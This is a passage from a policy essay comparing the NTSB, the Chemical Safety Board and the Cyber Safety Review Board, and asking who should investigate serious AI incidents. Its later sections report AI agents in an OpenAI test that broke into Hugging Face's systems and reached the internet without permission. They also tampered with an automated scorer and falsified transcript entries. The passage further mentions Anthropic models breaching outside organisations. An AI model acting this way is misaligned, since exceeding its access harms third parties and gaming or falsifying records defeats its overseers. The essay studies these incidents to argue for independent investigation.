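Four of the eight older recommendations in the table count as acceptable if the carmakers' majority grade is used for H-17-42. That is 50 percent on the board's usual formula, compared with its headline rate of 82 percent. The rate would fall to 25 percent if the two generous grades did not count as acceptable. Eight recommendations are too few to support a general conclusion, but they suggest that the headline rate is a poor guide to how NHTSA treats advice about automation.

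Thomas Chapman, a board member, accused NHTSA of a "lack of leadership" on driver assistance (Shepardson). NHTSA said it had three open investigations of BlueCruise and would review the recommendations, and Ford promised to give them "serious consideration" (Shepardson). But NHTSA had also recently issued a standard for automatic braking that covers cars approaching stationary cars at highway speeds and at night. Braking that met the standard might have prevented both Ford crashes or made them less severe.

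The board may have influenced Ford before investigating it. Unlike the Teslas in the earlier crashes, Ford's Mach-E restricts hands-free driving to approved roads and tracks the driver's eyes. Those features match what the board asked six other carmakers for in 2017. But European regulators and independent testing bodies were also pushing for driver monitoring, so it's hard to say how much credit the board deserves.

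### School buses in Austin

During the 2025 school year, school bus cameras in Austin, Texas, repeatedly filmed Waymo's driverless taxis passing buses that had stopped for children. Texas officials had counted at least 19 cases when Waymo recalled its software in December (Reuters, *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, 2026). The count had reached 23 when the board opened an investigation on 23 January 2026 (Blad, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, 2026). None of the cases involved a collision.

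The early findings show why the software can't be studied alone. On 12 January one of the taxis sent a question to a remote worker in Michigan, who wrongly answered "No", according to the NTSB. The taxi then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Six vehicles passed that bus in all. Waymo says its cars perform better around school buses than human drivers do, and cites more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers in Austin (CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*). That total is weak evidence without the number of times each group encountered a stopped school bus.

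The board is also investigating a Waymo taxi that hit a child in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). The child ran out from behind a parked car and had minor injuries. Waymo says that its taxi braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The 14 mph figure comes from Waymo's own model, and the investigation gives someone outside the company a chance to check it.

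In Austin the board depends less on the company than it did in the Ford cases, because the school district has its own video and is a party to the investigation. The district also kept reporting violations after Waymo said it had fixed the problem. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the fix was complete on 17 November 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

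That shows the fix was incomplete, but it may still have helped, since there was much more time for incidents after that date than in the part of the school year before it. Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

NHTSA's investigation led to a recall within months, while the board has not yet published a final report. CBS News gave a timetable of 12 to 14 months, which would mean early 2027, and Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected 12 to 24 months. Waymo can update its software many times in that period, so the report may describe a version that no taxi still uses. The report's findings on how Waymo trains and supervises its remote workers would probably stay useful longer.

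## What happened when the model was copied in other fields?

The United States has copied the NTSB at least twice, both times without giving the new board the power to regulate. The Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) investigates industrial chemical accidents and has survived repeated attempts to abolish it. The Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) reviewed major computer break-ins, but it lost all its members in a single day, less than three years after it started work.

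### A tenth of the size

Congress created the CSB in the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act. It was frustrated that existing agencies weren't investigating major chemical disasters adequately, and it modelled the board on the NTSB, according to WTOP News' *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia’s chemical disasters* (2026). The board didn't open until January 1998. The president fills its five seats with the Senate's approval, as at the NTSB. The board can subpoena evidence and enter accident sites, but it can't fine anyone.

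The CSB had 42 staff on 30 September 2025 and a yearly budget of $14.4 million, according to its *Performance and Accountability Report* (2026). Both figures are about a tenth of the NTSB's. Companies reported 120 serious chemical accidents to the CSB that year, and it sent investigators to six. The law requires it to investigate any release that kills or seriously injures a member of the public, but it has to skip most other accidents. In 2025 it began publishing short summaries of accidents it couldn't attend.

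Two regulators, the EPA and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), also investigate chemical accidents. Jordan Barab, a former deputy head of OSHA, told WTOP News that the regulators mainly look for broken rules, whereas the CSB tries to find out why the accident happened.

An explosion at a Shell plastics plant in Monaca, Pennsylvania, in June 2025 shows the difference. Two valves opened at the same time and let flammable gas flow back into a furnace. The CSB found that the control screen showed three nearly identical valves, with labels that differed mainly in the last digit. The engineer assigned to the job had never done it before. Chemical Processing's *CSB Finds Engineering, HMI Issues in Shell Furnace Explosion* reports that Shell knew a backflow could kill people but relied on 11 procedures to prevent it instead of available equipment. A confusing screen may not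 break any rule, so an inspector looking for violations could easily have ignored it.

### Closed doesn't mean accepted

By September 2025 the CSB had issued 1,025 recommendations and closed 902 of them, or 88 percent. By August 2026 its website listed 1,054, with the same share closed. The NTSB's figure of 82 percent is the share of recommendations accepted, not closed, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

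The CSB uses status labels much like the NTSB's, and it can close a recommendation that the recipient ignored. In October 2020, for example, it closed four recommendations to AL Solutions, a company that had had a fatal dust explosion, as "Unacceptable Action/No Response Received". All four count towards the 88 percent of CSB recommendations that are closed. The NTSB has closed about 93 percent of its own. The CSB's headline totals don't separate acceptances from refusals, so readers can't calculate an acceptance rate from them.

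The closure rate also tends to rise with time. It was about 76 percent in 2013, according to The Pump Handle (2013), a public-health blog. In the year to September 2025, the CSB issued 25 recommendations and closed 51, which would have raised the rate whether or not recipients did what the CSB recommended.

The CSB has had trouble with OSHA, the main regulator that receives its recommendations. In July 2013, seven recommendations to OSHA about accidents between 2001 and 2010 were still labeled as awaiting a response. OSHA may have replied, because the CSB also used that label when its own staff or members hadn't finished assessing a reply. But some of the accidents were more than ten years old, and critics thought the board should have pressed harder. The board held a public meeting to consider downgrading OSHA's responses to "unacceptable". According to The Pump Handle, the board took care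 at the meeting to acknowledge OSHA's progress and the obstacles to acting faster.

The Clean Air Act gives the EPA and the Secretary of Labor, whose department includes OSHA, 180 days to answer a recommendation from the Chemical Safety Board (CSB), twice as long as the Secretary of Transportation gets to answer the NTSB. Companies don't have to answer. In 2021 an explosion at the Yenkin-Majestic resin plant in Columbus, Ohio, killed one worker and put eight in hospital. The CSB sent the company five recommendations in December 2023 and wrote again in February 2026. On 1 September 2026 the company pleaded guilty to federal criminal charges over the explosion. The CSB wrote again nine days later and still got no reply, according to Processing Magazine's *CSB renews call for safety action after fatal Ohio resin plant explosion*. Tesla had treated the NTSB in much the same way, so a better-known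 board might not have done better.

The CSB has one unusual way to reach people without a regulator's help, which is to make animated videos that reconstruct accidents. The 101 videos on its YouTube page have had more than 70 million views. Some viewers presumably run chemical plants, but view counts are even weaker evidence of safer practice than closed recommendations.

### Feuds and a backlog

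The CSB was partly to blame for its worst years. While Rafael Moure-Eraso was chairman, the agency's inspector general reported poor file-keeping, investigator turnover of 15 percent a year and a backlog of investigations with no plan for finishing them. Moure-Eraso put voluntary turnover at 9 percent.

The Chemical Safety Board had 14 unfinished investigations when President Biden took office in 2021, according to Truthout, after staff shortages and months of conflict between the board and its Trump-appointed head, Katherine Lemos. She left in July 2022. That September, the inspector general again found that leadership problems, too few staff and unclear investigation procedures had interfered with the board's work, according to Safety+Health's *EPA Inspector General report points out problems at Chemical Safety Board*. Safety+Health had reported similar complaints under Moure-Eraso, so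 one chair or one president can't fully explain the problems.

The board recovered quickly under its next chair, Steve Owens. By December 2023 it had cleared its backlog, which included cases dating back to 2016. The four reports it finished in the 2025 fiscal year took between 12 and 16 months, about as long as a major NTSB investigation. The board made these gains with two or three members and no large increase in funding, so better management probably explains much of the improvement.

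Small agencies are especially vulnerable to such problems. A feud among the leaders or a few resignations could stop a large share of the CSB's investigations, while the NTSB would still have hundreds of people at work.

### A budget request for nothing

President Trump has repeatedly proposed abolishing the CSB since his first term, and Congress has refused each time. King & Spalding's *Chemical Safety Board Retains Funding in FY 2026 Budget* (2026) reports that Congress kept the board's funding for 2026. The board's own *Budget Request FY 2027* consists of little more than a statement that the president proposed $0. Barab told The Spokesman-Review that such a request amounted to "please kill us", and thought the White House had imposed it. He is probably right, since the board's annual report had just called the board one of the most productive agencies in the government.

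The White House argues that the CSB duplicates the work of the EPA and OSHA. There is some overlap, because several agencies may send people to the same accident. The White House also argued, in a passage quoted by Truthout, that the work "should reside within agencies that have authorities to issue regulations". Moving it there would end the separation of learning from changing that McCray and colleagues described. In 2026 the CSB called a plan to weaken the EPA's chemical accident rules "a significant step backwards", a criticism that EPA investigators could hardly have published about their own agency.

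On 26 May 2026 a tank failed at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, killing 11 workers. The CSB opened an investigation within a day. The House Appropriations Committee was then about to consider cutting the board's budget to about $8.2 million, according to Chemical Processing's *Congress Considers Drastic Budget Cuts to Chemical Safety Board*. KIRO 7's *Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board at risk of losing funding* (2026) reports that the committee approved $14 million instead. The disaster may have helped, although Congress had also protected the board in years without one.

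The 2027 budget was still unsettled after that vote, and in September Congress passed a stopgap that funds federal agencies until 11 December 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). The board has kept working, and in August it reported that an inspection had found the Longview tank's walls thinning months before the tank failed.

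### A review board for computer break-ins

The Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) had a much weaker start. President Biden ordered the Department of Homeland Security to create it in 2021, and the department did so in February 2022. Its 20 members came from government and industry and kept their usual jobs. The department's cybersecurity agency managed and paid for the board, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Push to Revive Cyber Safety Review Board*. The board had no subpoena power, so it depended on companies agreeing to talk. In 2023 the department asked Congress to establish the board in law and give it subpoena power, but Congress did neither.

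It completed three reviews:

- The first, in July 2022, was about Log4j, a free piece of software built into thousands of products. The board expected copies with a serious flaw to remain in use for a decade or longer.
- The second, in August 2023, covered Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers, some of them teenagers, who broke into large companies with simple tricks such as taking over employees' phone numbers. The board urged companies to stop relying on login codes sent by text message.
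- The third, in April 2024, examined how hackers had broken into Microsoft's email service.

The president's order had told the board to start with the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian hackers entered government networks through a software update, but the board never reviewed the attack. A board required by law to investigate such attacks, as the NTSB is for plane crashes, would have had trouble avoiding it.

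### What the board told Microsoft

In May and June 2023, hackers whom the board linked to the Chinese government read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people. The victims included the Secretary of Commerce and the American ambassador in Beijing.

The hackers had obtained a digital key that Microsoft made in 2016. Microsoft's systems used such keys to sign tokens, the electronic passes that let users into their accounts, so anyone with the key could forge them. Microsoft should have retired the key in 2021, but it had stopped replacing these keys after a manual replacement caused an outage. The key was supposed to work only for personal accounts, but a separate flaw let it open business and government accounts too. The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did, because it paid extra for detailed activity logs and had written its own alert.

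The board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and blamed a chain of avoidable errors and an inadequate security culture at Microsoft. It could not establish how the hackers got the key, because Microsoft didn't know. Microsoft had published a likely explanation in September 2023 but later found no evidence for it. The company corrected the statement only in March 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly. The CSRB was checking Microsoft's account much as the NTSB checks a manufacturer's account of a failure.

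Its 25 recommendations went to Microsoft, other cloud companies and the government. It wanted Microsoft's chief executive and directors to publish a plan, with dates, for security reforms and to consider delaying new features until security had improved. It asked all cloud companies to handle keys more safely and to include basic security logs at no extra charge.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a House committee in June 2024 that the company accepted responsibility for every problem the board had identified in its report and was acting on all 16 recommendations that applied to it. Microsoft expanded an existing security programme, tied part of senior executives' pay to security, and later moved its signing keys into better-protected hardware.

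This was an impressive result for a body with no legal power over the company, but the board's report may not have been the only cause. Microsoft sells a great deal of software to the government whose email it had failed to protect, and in January 2024 it disclosed another serious break-in, by Russian hackers. It had also begun its security programme and promised free logs before the report came out. The board had no public system for grading responses, so most of the evidence that Microsoft carried out the recommendations comes from Microsoft.

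### Conflicts of interest, and a memo

The companies that understood the attacks best could also gain from the findings. The deputy chair, Heather Adkins, worked for Google, which competes with Microsoft for email customers. She recused herself from the Microsoft review, and another member took her place. That was the right decision, but such recusals meant the board lost expertise whenever it examined a large technology company. The NTSB, by contrast, can draw on a company's engineers through its party system.

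Government members had conflicts too. A senior Homeland Security official chaired the board, which would have made it awkward for the board to investigate the department. According to MeriTalk, critics also complained that outsiders couldn't tell how the board chose its cases or members. There is no evidence that a conflict changed any of the three reports.

On 20 January 2025, the first day of President Trump's second term, the acting secretary of homeland security ended all memberships of the department's advisory committees in a memo about "eliminating the misuse of resources". The Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign that had reached at least nine telecommunications companies, according to The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*. The dismissals stopped the review. Most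 accounts say that all the board's members were dismissed, but Nextgov's *DHS cyber review board cleaned out in Trump move* (2025) says that only those from outside government were.

A former adviser to two of the department's other committees argued in *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025) that the decision was purely political and would produce committees that told the department what it wanted to hear. The memo shows that the department could stop the investigation without having to give a reason, but it isn't good evidence that anyone wanted to stop this particular one, because it applied to every committee.

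The department said in February 2025 that it would bring the board back "at the right time". In March Andrew Garbarino, a Republican who chaired the House cybersecurity subcommittee, said he was concerned that the board's structure had held it back, and in May four Democratic senators asked for its immediate return. There is no sign of a replacement. The cybersecurity measures the White House announced in November 2026 included hundreds of new staff and faster repairs to government software, but IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left* mentions no review board.

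### The three boards side by side

| | NTSB | CSB | CSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Act of Congress; separate agency | Act of Congress; separate agency | Executive order; part of Homeland Security |
| Full-time staff | 416 | 42 | No full-time members; borrowed support staff |
| Compulsory evidence | Subpoenas and access to sites | Subpoenas and access to sites | None |
| Duty to reply | Secretary of Transportation, within 90 days | EPA and Secretary of Labor, within 180 days | None |
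| Tracking of recommendations | Public status labels; 82% accepted | Public status labels; 88% closed | No public status labels |
| Conflict rules | Companies help gather facts but take no part in the analysis | Full-time federal officials investigate and decide | Members kept outside jobs and stood aside from some reviews |
| Protection from dismissal | Removal only for cause, until a judge rejected the limit in 2026 | Similar wording in law, now doubtful | None |

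The three boards differ in too many ways for the table to show which feature gives a board influence. The NTSB has ten times the CSB's staff and three decades more experience. It also deals mostly with one strong aviation regulator and a few large airlines, while the CSB has to persuade thousands of separate plants, and having the NTSB's budget wouldn't change that.

A subpoena can produce documents about what went wrong, but it can't make a company fix it. The CSB has subpoena power, yet it couldn't get Yenkin-Majestic to answer a letter about the board's recommendations. The CSRB got a detailed account of Microsoft's failures without subpoena power, but Microsoft chose to cooperate, and the CSRB never published a review of a company that had refused.

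The comparison is more useful for understanding why boards survive, because the same administration tried to get rid of both smaller boards. It emptied the CSRB with a memo, but it needed Congress to cut off funding to close the CSB, and Congress refused. Congress may have valued the CSB more, but the need for a vote also gave the CSB's supporters a chance to defend it, which the CSRB's supporters never had.

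However, an act of Congress can't fill the CSB's empty seats. The board hasn't had all five members since 2011, according to AIHA (2026), an association of workplace-health scientists. Since July 2025 it has had only two, Owens and Sylvia Johnson. Its rules let two members do business if they agree, which the NTSB's law would not allow. But the EPA Office of Inspector General's *The CSB’s Fiscal Year 2026 Top Management Challenges* (2026) warns that a single member couldn't approve reports or recommendations. Both members' terms end in February 2027, according to Safety+Health's *Inspector general says vacant seats may hinder Chemical Safety Board’s effectiveness*. If they leave and the president nominates nobody, the CSB could be fully funded but unable to publish its findings on Longview.

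## Who investigates serious AI incidents now?

No American agency has the job of finding out why an AI system did serious harm. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks without a person directing each step, when the agents broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI investigated the break-in itself and invited three outside researchers to examine part of it. The researchers published a long and candid report, but OpenAI chose which dates they could examine and had the right to remove non-public information from their report.

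### Who disclosed it, and when

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's agents were inside parts of its systems from 11 to 13 July, when Hugging Face shut them out. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, before anyone had traced it to OpenAI. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer checking whether its own data was affected (Forlini, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026).

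On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI's staff to the agents. The next day they connected the agents to the break-in and told Hugging Face, and on 21 July OpenAI announced its role. The company acted promptly once it knew, but it had taken about a week to notice.

OpenAI (2026) said in its first statement and later updates that it was working with outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, and that its own safety committees would review the results. It gave a talk at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August and published a 37-page technical report on 26 August. Hugging Face had published its own account in July, and Forlini found it more technical than OpenAI's.

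In the technical report, OpenAI itself disclosed the most damaging facts about the company. It said that in late May an internal team had seen an agent use an unauthorised message board and reach the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. The company made repairs after an outage on 4 July and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, four days before the break-in.

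OpenAI wrote in the report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The company's blog post *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, used "should" instead of "could". Nobody outside the company had the job of asking who made the decision on 27 June and what they knew, as an outside investigator would.

### The terms of the outside inquiry

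The outside researchers were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Wijk and colleagues say Greenblatt was working under contract to METR. OpenAI asked the two organisations to do the work, and they reached an agreement on 29 July.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the terms of their investigation in unusual detail in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They took no fee, in line with METR's policy, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, which they valued at about $400,000. They were originally due to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data, for a total of six days.

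They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions to investigate, including which models took part, what instructions the agents had received and whether the agents tried to hide what they were doing. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such inquiries. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour.

The agreement left out a great deal:

- the message boards that agents had used during training since May
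- the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July
- how training had produced the behaviour, and whether it was part of a wider pattern
- how well OpenAI's safeguards, its investigation and its planned remedies worked

Within those limits, the researchers had good access. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning and 1.2 million entries from the message board. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. But they couldn't run the main model involved, because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident, and they couldn't search the company's systems themselves.

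METR had asked for more access than the Hugging Face inquiry had. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough investigation needs the ability to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour and search the training data. The inquiry had the transcripts and interviews but none of these three abilities.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except the general scope and terms of the work. The private version contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the published version, and the researchers paraphrased some of the others. They stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they said otherwise. That statement is a useful protection because it gave them a way to report a serious disagreement without revealing the confidential information.

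METR depends on companies inviting it in, which creates a less visible pressure. Wijk and colleagues admit that they worried about discouraging other developers from inviting METR in, and that this affected their judgement calls during drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions. NTSB investigators don't have this worry, because airlines can't choose whether the NTSB investigates a crash.

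### What the outsiders added

OpenAI first said that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to get the answers to their test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of starting to cooperate. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scoring worked, so that they could make those answers look legitimate. By late August OpenAI also described this concern with scoring, though it still called the search for solutions a primary driver.

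The researchers also found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board during the period they studied, and that about 700 of those joined the attack. Forlini noticed that OpenAI's report left out the specific instructions the company had given the agents. Wijk and colleagues summarize those instructions and say they made clear that an agent could use only one intended method to solve its task. This makes it harder to blame the break-in on a careless instruction.

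Perhaps the researchers' most important finding for future investigators is that agents had deliberately falsified entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts. Every case they found was a small, obvious test, but they couldn't rule out more convincing forgeries. They also had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had itself taken part in the attack. It made mistakes and sometimes described the agents' conduct too charitably. The researchers found no sign that it had lied to them but weren't confident they would have noticed.

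Outsiders still have to take some of OpenAI's claims on trust. The company says, for example, that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may well be true, but the researchers' remit did not include how well safeguards work.

### Compared with an NTSB investigation

| Step | NTSB, after a plane crash | The Hugging Face break-in |
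|---|---|---|
| Legal mandate | The law requires an investigation | OpenAI chose to invite outsiders |
| Compulsory evidence | Subpoenas, sworn testimony, access to the site | None; the researchers could only ask |
| Preserved records | The board examines the wreckage and reads the recorders | OpenAI held the records and extracted the data |
| Public hearing | Sometimes; otherwise a public file of evidence | No hearing; selected excerpts and data in the report |
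| Probable cause | Members vote on a formal finding in public | Preliminary answers to seven questions |
| Recommendations | Numbered, public and addressed to named recipients | Remedies were out of scope; OpenAI wrote its own plan |
| Follow-up | The board grades each response | No outside body has to check the plan |
| Time to publication | Usually 12 to 18 months | About six weeks |

The outside inquiry was much faster than an NTSB investigation, and speed matters when a company may release its next model within months. But the NTSB can issue urgent recommendations as a quick warning and still complete a full investigation.

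The inquiry also reversed the party system, because the independent experts joined an investigation that the manufacturer ran. OpenAI could comment on the researchers' drafts, and the researchers changed some of their emphasis and tone in response. The NTSB would have put a party's proposed findings in the public docket.

OpenAI could present its own version of events during the inquiry. It gave its Black Hat talk on the day the researchers began their second visit. The NTSB punished Boeing for similar conduct in 2024. An equally strict rule might have done harm here, though, because other companies needed to know quickly what the agents could do.

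Control of the evidence matters even when a company cooperates. On 5 July, OpenAI took the damaged server offline and preserved its storage. The replacement server started with an empty message board. Wijk and colleagues saw only one transcript from before the change, and relied on OpenAI's assurance that they had missed no critical steps in between. There is no evidence that OpenAI hid anything, but an investigator with the NTSB's powers could have demanded the stored data and checked.

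Anthropic, another frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models), had a similar problem. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. The public learned of the earliest activity months after it happened. In OpenAI's case the delay was only days, partly because Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems and announced it.

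### Reporting laws already on the books

The laws passed so far mostly require companies to report incidents to a government. Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act, for instance, covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which broadly means the most powerful ones. Since August 2025, their developers have had to report serious incidents and possible remedies to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The AI Office can also request documents and evaluate models, but it is the regulator, so the Act, unlike American aviation law, doesn't separate the investigator from the rule-maker.

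The Act has a more detailed procedure for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Companies normally have 15 days to report a serious incident and must then investigate it themselves. They must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could spoil a later inquiry into the cause. This is a sensible way to preserve evidence, and OpenAI's wiped message board shows why such a rule is needed. But the EU has postponed its main high-risk requirements to December 2027 and August 2028.

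California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The reports are confidential, though the office must publish anonymised summaries from 2027.

It isn't clear whether the Hugging Face break-in would count. Most of the law's definitions require death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has already caused harm. One covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's test measured hacking skill rather than deception, which favours reporting. But Wijk and colleagues found that the agents aimed their tampering at an automated scorer, not at people, which weakens the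 case for reporting.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to report a safety incident to the state within 72 hours. California's law also requires reporting, but neither law creates an independent investigator.

### Bills in Congress

| Measure | What it would create | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Incident reporting, emergency shutdown orders and checks on compliance | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
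| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Incident reporting and audits by licensed organisations | In the House Energy and Commerce Committee; a sponsor is rewriting it |
| White House accord | An outside auditor for each company | Signed in September 2026; voluntary |

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI admitted its role. The bill would give companies 15 days to report an incident to the Department of Homeland Security, which could then order them to slow or shut down a system. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day. The bill covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earn at least $500 million a year.

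The bill might not cover the attack on Hugging Face that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that a covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming is deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses). The bill also covers only systems that a company offers to others, but an unreleased research model drove the attack.

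A reasonable counterargument is that the break-in at Hugging Face happened outside the test, which was supposed to stay inside OpenAI's systems. Also, about 5 percent of the agents involved ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. But a company deciding whether to report within 15 days shouldn't have to settle that argument first. Congress could exclude ordinary test results but cover any test that affects someone else's computers.

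The bill does include some of the powers an investigator would need. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, a company that received an emergency order would have to preserve the model and its operating records, and officials could carry out inspections and forensic reviews. But officials would use these to check whether the company had obeyed the order. The duty to preserve records also depends on an order, so it might never apply to a company that shut its system down voluntarily, as OpenAI did with its research model.

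The FRONTIER Act relies more on auditors. A new under secretary of commerce would license independent organisations to assess companies' practices and how they respond to risks they detect, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The commerce secretary could restrict a company's AI development if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

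The bill grew out of a June draft called the Great American AI Act. The draft would have required large developers to hire a licensed auditor every six months and give it full access to records, staff and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). That is much better access than METR and Redwood had. But the auditor's job would have been to check whether the company was following its own safety plan. Such an audit could easily miss dangers the plan had overlooked, and accident investigations often find dangers of that kind. The company would also have chosen its auditor.

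Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting and to override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, hasn't agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The version they introduced would have stopped states from adding their own duties on incident reporting and audits. It could therefore have replaced state reporting laws that already exist, or soon will, with a federal system that still had to be built.

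The White House accord could bring in auditors sooner, because it doesn't need Congress. President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed it on 29 September. The Associated Press reported that each company promised to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. But nobody can enforce the accord in court, and an auditor who reviews a company's controls doesn't necessarily investigate particular incidents.

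In November more than two dozen House members formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to use its contacts in industry, government and intelligence to assess why AI systems fail. It could be useful in the first days after an incident, but a caucus has no subpoena power, so it will depend on what companies choose to tell it.

Congressional committees can issue subpoenas, so one could demand the records from May and June that METR and Redwood didn't see. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, and Lau and colleagues report that their oversight plans include how AI companies disclose safety incidents. But the politicians running a committee would have party interests to consider, and the committee would have no duty to investigate the next incident. Pending bills that don't pass in the next few weeks will lapse when the new Congress begins on 3 January, and their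 sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

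## Which parts of the model carry over to AI, and which do not?

People have been proposing an NTSB for software for about ten years. In 2016 Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, suggested a National Algorithm Safety Board. It would review how important programs work, investigate their failures and tell the public about them, according to Quartz's *A pioneering computer scientist wants algorithms to be regulated like cars*. He was concerned about everyday harms as well as disasters. Maryland Today summarises a later essay in which he warned that a faulty algorithm could deprive someone of a job or a loan, or lead to a false accusation of a crime.

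More recent proposals mainly concern AI agents and the companies that train the most capable models. Most borrow from aviation, but they differ in what they borrow.

### Five proposals

Shneiderman left open how much power his board should have. His lecture slides, *Algorithmic Accountability* (2017), list subpoena power, which the NTSB has, and "powers to enforce recommendations", which it doesn't. According to GeekWire, he said in 2019 that the board might instead be a "SWAT team" of specialists who join other agencies' investigations in fields from health care to highway safety.

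Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a much stronger body. Before releasing a frontier model, a company would have to write a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by test results, that the model doesn't pose an unacceptable risk of, say, a large cyberattack. Any later event that weakened a claim in the argument would count as an incident. The company would have to report it to a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it, and the agency could then examine the model and order changes.

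In Ortega's worked example, someone uses a model to write deceptive emails to the staff of an electricity grid. The company had claimed in its case that its safeguards would prevent this, so it reports the event six hours after discovering it. The agency finds the trick that got past the safeguards and requires companies to test future models against similar tricks. In aviation, the NTSB would find the trick and the FAA would decide whether to require the tests.

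Senator Ed Markey's Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act, introduced in September 2026, is the proposal closest to the NTSB model. The president would appoint the board's five members and the Senate would confirm them, according to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*. The board could subpoena evidence but could not regulate.

The other two proposals would collect incident reports. One is a voluntary government hub, which *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) estimated would cost $10 million to $25 million a year. The other is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which a technology industry alliance proposed in August 2026.

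| Proposal | Home | What would trigger it | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shneiderman: algorithms board | A new independent board, or a team that helps other agencies | Failures of high-stakes algorithms | Public reports; subpoenas and enforcement left open |
| Croxton and colleagues: reporting hub | Probably the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Any incident or hazard that someone chooses to report | Follow-up on credible reports; no enforcement |
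| Ortega: incident regime | An unnamed government agency | An event that weakens a company's national security case | Access to models and records; binding orders |
| Markey's bill | A new federal board | Major cybersecurity incidents and near misses | Subpoenas and public reports; no regulation |
| SAFE | An industry alliance | AI security incidents at member organisations | Only what members agree to |

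The triggers would leave gaps. Ortega's proposal covers only publicly available models, but an unreleased model drove most of the attack on Hugging Face. Markey's board would investigate cyberattacks by AI agents, but probably not a biased loan program. Ortega also admits that a company could have fewer reportable incidents by making fewer claims in its case. As one remedy, he suggests that the agency review each case before release and require some broad claims.

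None of these bodies exists yet, so the best way to judge them is to ask whether AI provides what the NTSB relies on. Even a poor fit would be informative, because it would show which policies won't transfer. Hatz (2025) makes this argument in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works that drew lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Hatz was responding to a common objection that AI is too different, since it has many uses, is hard to detect and changes quickly.

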